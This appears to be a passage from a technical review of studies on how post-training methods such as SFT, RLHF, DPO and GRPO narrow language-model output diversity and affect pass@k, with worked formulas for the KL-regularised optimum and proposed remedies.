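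They then tested whether the base model could restore some of the variety during generation. Their method, conformative decoding, averages the two models' log-probabilities for each token that passes the instruct model's top-p filter. If the instruct model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives each 0.5, the mixture gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Diversity within prompts rose significantly for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, without a loss of precision, the share of the model's stories that resemble human ones. The gains were modest, perhaps because the filter still excludes tokens to which the instruct model gives very low probability. The method also requires running both models.

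### SFT on mathematics

Dang and colleagues tested whether training a model to imitate correct solutions, without preference data, can narrow its outputs. They trained Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten passes each over 30,000 mathematics problems reworded from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. At checkpoints saved during training, they sampled 100 solutions per test problem.

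Pass@1 kept improving as training went on, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. The models, data and training objective stayed the same, so longer SFT alone produced the decline. The size of the decline depended on the sampling method. With the best temperature for each checkpoint, the Qwen model's pass@8 on GSM8K fell from 76.0% at its best checkpoint to 73.7% at the last. With tuned top-p sampling, it fell from 75.7% to 69.4%.

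Dang and colleagues also measured the diversity of Gemma's solutions by counting distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and by comparing the solutions' embeddings. Diversity fell on all three measures as training continued. The model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each problem, and its success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 and 1. Mathematically, this shift can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k.

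Dang and colleagues showed how this can happen without preferences or rewards by training a linear classifier on data with 1,000 features. After the classifier could separate the training examples perfectly, further training kept increasing the size of its weights, which pushed its predicted probabilities on new examples towards 0 or 1. Its pass@1 continued to improve while its pass@k fell. Overconfidence after long training on a fixed dataset may therefore explain much of the decline in the language models, although a linear classifier is very different from a language model.

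The effect was weaker in a larger model with more varied data. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and programming questions with answers written by DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on AIME 2024. The number of distinct answers still fell. Pass@16 and pass@32 did not decline, but their growth slowed early while pass@1 rose at a constant rate. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so small changes in these curves are uncertain.

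Reinforcement learning did not restore the diversity that SFT had removed. When Dang and colleagues continued training Qwen-2.5-0.5B with PPO from several SFT checkpoints, pass@1 improved further, but pass@k at larger k could still fall. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* also reports that neither reinforcement learning nor training a model on its own outputs restored pass@k.

Dang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can reduce diversity further. Suppose two strategies always succeed and the model uses each half of the time. If it happens to draw the first, the update makes that strategy slightly more likely to be drawn and reinforced again. Both strategies earn the same reward, so nothing pulls the model back to an even split. The updates also shrink as the model becomes more certain, so it settles on one strategy. The proof covers any number of equally good strategies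 under two common algorithms, if the learning rate is small and there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, in the case the paper analyses, the proportions among the good strategies end where they began. The proof treats each strategy as a separate option with its own probability, whereas real models share weights between strategies and problems.

### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

An obvious remedy is to stop SFT early, when pass@k is at its peak, but that gives up the later gains in pass@1. Dang and colleagues instead averaged the weights of two checkpoints:

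w = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late

Here w_early is usually the checkpoint after the first pass over the data. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either checkpoint. Earlier work introduced this technique, called WiSE-FT, to make fine-tuned models more robust to unfamiliar inputs by averaging their weights with the pretrained weights.

The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one, recovering almost all of the loss. As SFT continued, the averaged model improved at both small and large k. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the variation in the last Gemma checkpoint's success rates across problems, but it also lowered the average success rate. Averaging the weights reduced the variation and raised the average.

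Averaging also helped search when selection was imperfect. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the last SFT checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among the candidates. Dang and colleagues also trained models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards each answer according to how it compares with others sampled for the same problem. Training from the averaged weights reached a higher pass@1 with less data than training from an early or a late checkpoint.

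This is strong evidence that higher accuracy does not have to reduce diversity in these models. Combining two checkpoints from the same run produced a model that was better on both counts, which could not happen if the loss were unavoidable. However, Dang and colleagues did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters, or weights from before and after preference training.

### Diversity changed but pass@k did not

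In all of Dang and colleagues' experiments with the two small models, diversity and pass@k fell together. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, a workshop paper from October, describe a case where they did not. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems that it solved in some of eight attempts but not all. One version used GRPO without a KL penalty. Another used rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model imitates the shortest of its own correct solutions to each problem. A third added a KL penalty to RFT. They ran each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 100 new GSM8K problems, with 32 attempts at each:

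| Measure | RFT | RFT with KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Change in distinct answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Change in answer entropy | +0.091 | +0.082 | −0.164 |
| Final pass@1 | 57.1% | 57.4% | 63.4% |
| Final pass@8 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Final pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.9% |

In every run, all three diversity measures fell with GRPO and rose with both versions of RFT. GRPO had a clearly higher pass@1, but no method was consistently best at pass@8 or pass@32.

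Much of the change in the number of distinct answers came from differences in accuracy. GSM8K problems have one right answer, so a model that is right more often has fewer chances to give different wrong ones. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, GRPO's were only 2% to 3% less varied than RFT's. Among correct solutions, GRPO's wording was about 15% less varied, and cutting all solutions to the same length barely changed the gap. Different wordings of a correct solution don't help a search that needs only one, so it isn't surprising that pass@k was unaffected.

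GSM8K is also too easy to be informative at large k, since only about three of the 100 problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Rath and colleagues therefore tested 100 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, where pass@16 was below 67%. GRPO scored higher than both RFT versions at one and two attempts, but they detected no difference from four attempts on. The original model scored higher than every trained version at every k. RFT was significantly worse than the original at up to four attempts, by about 3 to 3.5 percentage points. GRPO's deficit grew from 0.7 points at one attempt to 3.7 at sixteen but was never statistically significant. RFT's higher diversity on GSM8K therefore did not prevent it from doing worse than the original model on harder problems.

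This small experiment trained one instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters for only 187 steps. Rath and colleagues estimate that their GSM8K test could have missed a difference of 2 to 3 points at pass@8 or pass@32. They stopped at 32 attempts on GSM8K and 16 on MATH-500, whereas Yue and colleagues' base models overtook the trained ones only at tens or hundreds of attempts. A logging error destroyed some of the data from one run of each version, so the results on correct and incorrect solutions rest on two seeds.

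Even the direction of the change may not carry over to larger models. Rath and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that GRPO raised token entropy in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that diversity loss is harmless, but it shows that a change in entropy or in the number of distinct answers is not enough to predict pass@k.

### What the designs isolate together

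The experiments hold different things fixed:

| Study | What it varies | What it leaves mixed together | Measure of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | RLHF after SFT | The reward's preferences and the PPO training | Best-of-16 quality, SFT model only |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | Stages of two released pipelines | Each stage's method, data and position | None |
| Dang and colleagues | Length of SFT | Fitting the data better and becoming overconfident | Pass@k, voting, selection by reward |
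| Rath and colleagues | GRPO or RFT from one model | Training objective and use of wrong answers | Pass@k up to 32 |

Kirk and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that RLHF can reduce per-input diversity in a model that has already had SFT. Diversity can also fall without preference data, as it did when Dang and colleagues ran ten passes of SFT on correct solutions. Imitation doesn't always have this effect, since Rath and colleagues' RFT increased diversity slightly after one pass over its prompts. Repeated training on the same data may explain the difference, but the models and the sources of their solutions also differed. Comparing SFT on the preferred answers with DPO on the same preference pairs would separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

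None of these experiments tested how preference training affects pass@k. Kirk et al. and Peeperkorn et al. studied preference training on summaries and stories, which have no correct answer to count. Dang et al. and Rath et al. measured pass@k but did not train on preferences. The controlled evidence therefore supports two separate findings: preference training can make outputs more alike, and long SFT can reduce the gain from repeated attempts. Connecting them would require measuring pass@k on the same problems immediately before and after an RLHF or DPO stage, with the temperature tuned for each model.

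## How much of the lost variety was error

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied even if its good answers differ as much as before. Suppose a base model solves a problem in half of its attempts and gives a new wrong answer each time it fails. If training removes the failures, most diversity scores fall, but a search loses no good answers. The same scores fall if training leaves the model with only one of several good methods, and a search may then lack the method it needs for a harder problem. To tell these cases apart, researchers have measured diversity among good outputs only, or counted how many different good outputs a model produces in a fixed number of attempts.

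### Diversity by stage in Olmo 3

The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who ran 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. One checkpoint was the base model, six were RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, and three came from the Think line. The other three came from a line called Instruct, which goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR as Think does. The table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks:

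| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is the change from the base model, but its SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint. That stage raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, a gain of 24 points.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think's SFT data consists of reasoning and answers written by two models, while Instruct's draws on more sources and leaves out the reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but Instruct was trained on both datasets, one after the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the broader dataset's effect on the base model. The two models were also trained on different preference pairs during DPO. A cleaner test would be to train the base model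 on each SFT dataset separately, then apply the same DPO stage to both models.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63 points of diversity on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a given program will output. On GSM8K, DPO added 21 points, and RLVR then removed 37.

RL-Zero kept most of the base model's diversity, but most of its models also changed little in other ways. These models solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model judging stories preferred RL-Zero's to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Some of the variety RL-Zero kept therefore consisted of mistakes and poor writing.

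### Diversity among correct outputs

A program can check whether an output is correct on six of the tasks. For these, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance twice, over all 16 outputs and over the correct ones alone. If post-training had only removed errors, the distance between correct outputs would not have changed.

On GSM8K, the distance among all outputs fell by 0.121, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model. Among correct outputs, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the loss therefore came from correct solutions becoming more similar, and the other 30% came from removing errors.

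The next table shows this share for each benchmark. The middle column gives the figures Karouzos and colleagues report, and the right-hand column repeats the GSM8K calculation with their scores for the final Think and Instruct models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | Stated share of the loss that was real narrowing | Share calculated from the final models |
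|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | 10% (Instruct) |

The columns roughly agree except on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, where the scores imply much more narrowing than the text does. The calculated figures imply that most of the lost variety was real narrowing rather than the removal of errors on every benchmark except HumanEval.

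The HumanEval result is the least reliable. Karouzos and colleagues give the base model's accuracy there as 18% in this analysis but 1.6% in another. They also report that the base model solved only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts. If that figure is right, the 18% must be wrong, because average accuracy can't exceed the share of problems solved at least once. If the true accuracy is near 1.6%, the base model's diversity among correct programs was measured on very few problems.

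A similar problem affects every hard benchmark to some degree. The distance between correct outputs can only be measured when a model gives at least two for the same prompt, so a weak model's average covers fewer and probably easier problems than a strong model's. Comparing the models only on prompts where both gave at least two correct outputs avoids this mismatch.

Comparing the structure of programs gives similar results. On MBPP, the average difference between the syntax trees of correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think.

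Another experiment by Karouzos and colleagues shows that variety can return along with errors. They made the Think models answer without reasoning first, by filling in an empty reasoning section. Diversity barely changed on most tasks, but for summaries of Reddit posts the distance between outputs doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This contradicts their conclusion that removing the reasoning never restores diversity. The summaries also became much worse, and a judge preferred them to reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% when the model reasoned first and 26.0% for the base model.

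### Whether the narrower models gained less from search

If the lost variety was useful, narrower models should gain less from extra attempts. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical answers, but Think had little room to improve. It solved 93% of the problems on its first attempt, and pass@16 was between 94% and 97% for every model. A vote can only return an answer that the model produced, so Think could have gained at most four points.

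Comparing models with similar accuracy avoids most of this ceiling. On MATH-Algebra, RL-Zero-Math and the Think model without reasoning both solved about 49% of problems on the first attempt. RL-Zero-Math's correct solutions were twice as diverse, and it gained about 15 points from voting, against 7 for Think. But the base model had almost the same accuracy, and it doesn't fit the pattern:

| Model | First attempt | Majority vote | Pass@16 | Distance between correct outputs |
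|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero-Math | 49% | 64% | 79% | 0.119 |
| Base | 50% | 59% | 76% | 0.119 |
| Think without reasoning | 49% | 56% | 68% | 0.055 |

The base model's correct solutions were as diverse as RL-Zero-Math's, but the base model gained only 9 points. It closed 37% of the gap between its first-attempt accuracy and its pass@16, about the same share as Think without reasoning (36%) and well below RL-Zero-Math (50%).

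Variety among correct solutions also can't directly change the result of a vote, because correct solutions that use different methods still give the same final answer. A model that can use more methods may also spread its errors across more wrong answers, which would help it in a vote, but the distance between its correct solutions doesn't measure how spread out its errors are.

These results also include a comparison that the earlier training experiments lacked, pass@k on the same problems immediately before and after a preference-training stage. In the Instruct line, DPO had these effects:

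| Benchmark | Embedding distance | First attempt | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Algebra | 0.132 → 0.071 | 56.2% → 51.4% | 83.2% → 81.6% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.179 → 0.096 | 26.5% → 23.0% | 61.0% → 54.9% |
| MBPP | 0.111 → 0.073 | 32.3% → 32.9% | 54.8% → 53.6% |
| HumanEval | 0.112 → 0.095 | 63.4% → 73.3% | 96.3% → 97.0% |
| CRUXEval | 0.218 → 0.068 | 32.4% → 32.9% | 73.6% → 84.5% |

Diversity fell on all five benchmarks, but pass@16 fell on three and rose on two. CRUXEval had the largest relative loss of diversity, and its pass@16 rose by 11 points. MATH-Geometry provides the strongest evidence that the loss was harmful, although first-attempt accuracy fell there too.

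At the end of post-training, Think and Instruct both had a higher pass@16 than the base model on MATH-Algebra, MATH-Geometry and IFEval, though their outputs were about 40% to 60% as diverse. Sixteen attempts are too few to test for the reversal that Yue and colleagues found with tens or hundreds of attempts. All the models ran at the same temperature, which may not have suited each of them. Some of the test text appeared in the post-training data, up to 30% of it for HumanEval.

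### Counting different programs that work

In a search with a limited number of attempts, the number of different usable candidates may matter more than the average difference between them. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call this effective semantic diversity. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input to a function but leave the model to decide what the function should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value for every test input, and two valid programs were different if their outputs differed on at least one input. The score is

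effective diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs generated

The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and their post-trained versions, including the Tulu series. Preference-tuned models scored 1.86 standard deviations lower than SFT models on embedding distance, but 0.77 higher on effective diversity.

Most of that gain came from models whose training ended with reinforcement learning. DPO models alone showed a smaller gain over SFT that was not statistically significant. But the reinforcement learning models had usually gone through DPO as well, and the two groups did not differ significantly when compared directly.

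Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs, the preference-tuned models' outputs were more repetitive than the SFT models'. The preference-tuned models still produced more distinct programs in total because more of their programs ran. The repetition is consistent with the Olmo 3 result that correct outputs became more alike. The higher total shows that an increase in good outputs can outweigh the repetition.

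The measure sets a low bar for quality, since a program that runs may still be useless. It also can't detect variety among correct solutions to an ordinary programming problem, because they all return the same outputs, whatever algorithm they use.

Shypula and colleagues report an even larger gain for creative writing, where a language model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The score for a pair is the two quality ratings multiplied together and then by the stories' dissimilarity, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality therefore counts twice, and two completely different stories with ratings of 0.5 score only 0.25. The scores in their appendix, however, don't show a clear gain from preference training. These are the averages over three prompt formats for the Tulu 3 models with 8 billion parameters, as percentages:

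| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Full recipe | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled effective diversity. DPO then raised quality by about half and cut diversity by nearly half, so effective diversity did not change. DPO also left it unchanged or slightly lower in two of the three other models tested at both stages. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had lower effective diversity than its base model with all three prompts, so post-training doesn't always raise it.

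### Several answers in one

A post-trained model may also put into one answer what a base model spreads over several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this with Meta's Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They sampled five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly from online forums.

By the usual measures, the chat model was less varied. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But its answers were about eleven times as long, and two long texts on one subject tend to share more words than two short ones.

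Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 classify each answer to the controversial questions as yes, no, both or other. The base model mostly argued for one side, but which side it argued for often changed between samples. The chat model usually presented both sides and did so more consistently. The researchers describe the base model as having distributional pluralism, in which views vary from one answer to the next, and the chat model as having Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

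Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer to the open-ended questions was and how much of its content a chat answer covered. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, so they concluded that most of the lost content was not worth keeping. With five samples per question, the test could easily miss a good idea that the base model produces once in a hundred attempts, and large-scale repeated sampling depends on such rare ideas.

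Part of the base model's variety came from how it was prompted. Placing three example questions and answers before each question, without changing the weights, raised its helpfulness score on the controversial questions from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, against 4.8 for the chat model. The overlap between its answers rose from 0.17 to 0.23 on those questions and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended ones, more than halfway to the chat model's 0.34.

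For advice or a contested question, one answer that covers several views can replace several samples. A program or a proof usually has to use one approach, so a search would need to split an answer that covers several approaches into separate candidates. PlanSearch does something similar when it turns a list of observations into different programs. Lake and colleagues did not test whether the content of long answers is useful in a search.

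### Why the measures disagree

These measures can give opposite results for the same outputs. Suppose a base model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Four are good and use three different approaches between them, and the other 12 fail in 12 different ways. After training, all 16 attempts are good. Thirteen use the same approach, and the other three each use a different one.

| Measure | Base | After training |
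|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs that differ | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Share of good pairs that differ | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Different good approaches | 3 | 4 |

An unfiltered score, like the ones Kirk and colleagues used to compare SFT with RLHF, shows a collapse in diversity. Under Karouzos and colleagues' method, 75% of that collapse counts as real narrowing, because the score fell by 0.48 for good pairs and by 0.64 for all pairs. Shypula and colleagues' count shows a gain in diversity. If the trained model instead wrote one long answer describing all four approaches every time, both pairwise scores would be zero, even though a reader would see more approaches than in any single answer from the base model.

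The studies also measure change from different starting points. Karouzos and colleagues report losses relative to the base model, while Shypula and colleagues found that preference training increased the diversity of programs relative to SFT models. A training stage can therefore increase diversity over the previous stage and still leave less than the base model had.

The number of samples can also change the ranking. In the example, the trained model finds more approaches in 16 attempts, but the base model might find more in 1,000 if it gives small probabilities to many other good approaches. Shypula and colleagues stopped at 32 programs per task and recommend testing whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

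## What theory says about why preference training narrows outputs

Post-training removes some mistakes, but it also reduces the variety among good answers. One possible reason is the preference-training objective that RLHF and DPO share, which is the expected reward minus a KL penalty. The model that maximises this objective has an exact formula, so we can calculate how varied its outputs would be if training worked perfectly.

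### The target of training

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible outputs y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Now define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for π_ref and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only model that maximises the objective. Perfect training therefore multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

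Z cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the reference model gives one answer nine times as often as the other, so does the trained model, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ, a smaller β shifts the ratio further toward the answer with the higher reward.

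Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, so the ratio after training is 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching people's preferences. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used for summarisation, the ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, and the model gives the first answer 99.97% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model would give the more popular answer:

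| People who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is of little use for search because that probability can still be very small. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.05, a user would need about 2,300 samples for an even chance of seeing the answer that 40% of people prefer.

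These figures assume rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. Only the ratio r/β affects the optimum, so the same β can be a strong penalty in one study and a weak one in another if their rewards are on different scales.

### Preference collapse

A small β is not the only way to lose a minority view. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the case of β = 1, where the reward term matches people's preferences exactly. Let q be the share of people who prefer the first of two answers, and s the first answer's share of the probability that the reference model gives to the pair. After training, the first answer's share is

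s·q / ( s·q + (1 − s)(1 − q) )

This equals q only if s is one half. If 60% of people prefer the first answer but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 14% of the time. If the reference model's share is 1%, the trained model's is 1.5%. When s is close to 0 or 1, people's preferences barely affect the trained model's output. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and they show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same broad family doesn't prevent it.

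They also checked whether real reference models are this lopsided by sampling pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculating s for each pair. s was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, adding 20 tokens makes a response roughly a million times less likely.

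However, these are probabilities of exact texts. A model can express an opinion often even if each text expressing it has a tiny probability, because there can be so many such texts. A lopsided ratio between two particular texts is normal in a model that writes long and varied answers, so it doesn't show that the model rarely expresses the opinion in the less likely text. Showing that would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express each opinion.

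Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so it reproduces a 60/40 split regardless of the reference model. Applied to all possible texts, the bonus would also reward nonsense, so they restrict it to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. At β = 1, the restricted bonus reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

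Matching preferences more closely did not increase variety in every setting. With Llama-2-7B at β = 0.1, the new method reduced the mismatch from 1.53 to between 1.33 and 1.40, but entropy was 0.82 to 0.90, lower than the 0.92 for standard RLHF. Responses also averaged 207 to 256 tokens instead of 131.

### Targets with one dominant answer

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that under common settings π* puts most of its probability on a single kind of answer, so successful training can itself reduce a model's diversity. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other when β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used.

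Their argument also covers RLVR, where correct answers usually get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. A correct method that was rare in the reference model then stays rare relative to the common one, and lowering β doesn't change this. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But equal rewards don't make the correct answers any less varied than they were in the reference model.

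For RLVR, the formula predicts that pass@k never falls. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimum solves it 99.6% of the time, with the same mixture of correct methods as before. The success rate rises on every problem that the reference model solves sometimes but not always. But Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook RLVR models at large k, and that a small KL penalty made pass@128 worse. The exact optimum can't explain either result on the problems used in training. Training may not have reached the optimum, or its changes may have helped on some problems and hurt on others.

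When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one dominates after training. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a reward of 0.75 and the other has a reward of 1 but is about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The two are equally likely after training when β is about 0.132. At β = 0.15, the lower-reward answer is about 1.3 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward answer is 1.8 times as likely, and at β = 0.01 it is about 10 billion times as likely. Only a narrow range of β keeps both answers common, and that range differs from pair to pair.

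Their remedy, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards:

1. Set a threshold for what counts as a good answer.
2. Among the good answers in a batch, find the one that the reference model considers most likely. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ).

The extra reward cancels the reference model's bias toward some good answers, so at the optimum all good answers are equally likely. If one good answer is nine times as likely as another under the reference model and β = 0.1, the rarer answer receives an extra reward of 0.22.

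GX-Chen and colleagues first tried this on a simple task, training Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. With ordinary training at several values of β, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The experiment supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. The two numbers earn the same reward, so under the formula, ordinary training should have kept the base model's ratio between them. Unless the base model almost never wrote one of the numbers, most runs favored one number far more than that ratio would. Random drift towards whichever answer the model happens to sample is a better explanation. Dang and colleagues proved that this drift occurs without a KL penalty, and a weak penalty may be too slow to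 correct it before training ends.

Two other papers also attribute the loss of diversity to something other than the location of the optimum. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes it to the reverse KL divergence, the direction used in the standard penalty, which it says reinforces the first successful answer found. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this behaviour is typical of restrictive distributions, such as a single bell curve, and that a flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the expected reward causes the collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. The results with 1 and 2 fit this account well, because any mixture of the two numbers earns the same expected reward and only the penalty favours keeping both.

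On open-ended requests, the benefits of MARA were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations and tested it on creative prompts. RLOO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that they modified, and they tried MARA with both directions of the KL divergence:

| Model | Reward from a second reward model | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
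| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and variety of wording, but embedding distance stayed below its original level. With standard errors of about 0.25, the number of distinct answers rose clearly only with the forward KL. MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so an idea that a model can word in a thousand ways would still receive far more probability than one it can word in ten.

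In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA produced about 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but it did not consistently improve broader measures of how much the molecules differed.

### When a stronger penalty reduces diversity

In theory, π* approaches the SFT model as β grows, and Kirk and colleagues' SFT model had more varied outputs. But the formula doesn't imply that diversity rises with every increase in β, so their finding that larger values of β lowered diversity doesn't necessarily contradict the theory.

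Suppose an SFT model can give 100 equally likely poor answers, one stock answer and ten equally likely excellent ones. The poor answers have a reward of 0, the stock answer 1 and the excellent answers 1.2. The formula gives:

| Model | Poor answers | Stock answer | Excellent answers | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 98% |
| β = 1 | 76% | 21% | 3% | 95% |
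| β = 0.2 | 5% | 73% | 22% | 46% |
| β = 0.05 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 91% |

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the answers worse and less varied. A moderate penalty removes the poor answers, but the stock answer still dominates because the reference model rarely gives excellent answers. Kirk and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the formula.

That doesn't rule out the possibility that PPO failed to reach the optimum. Measuring each trained model's KL divergence from the SFT model would help distinguish the two explanations. At the exact optimum, this divergence must shrink as β grows, so any increase with β would suggest that training fell short of the optimum.

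### DPO when every comparison agrees

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, show how the DPO loss follows from the formula for π*. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model replaces the difference between two rewards with a difference between log-ratios. Z cancels, and the result is the DPO loss. In the 60/40 example, the loss is lowest when the trained model favours the first answer by the same factor as before, about 3,325 at β = 0.05.

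If every comparison favours the same answer, the DPO loss has no minimum. The Bradley–Terry model gives a preference probability of 100% only when the difference in rewards is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's probability grows relative to the rejected answer's. In the limit, the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the preferred answer's falls to zero. A larger β reduces the lead needed to reach a given loss, but it doesn't change this limit.

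Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues developed this criticism of DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the problem as overfitting to the preference data, which weakens the effect of the KL penalty. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the separate reward model in RLHF is an important source of regularisation, and without it DPO can converge to a single answer.

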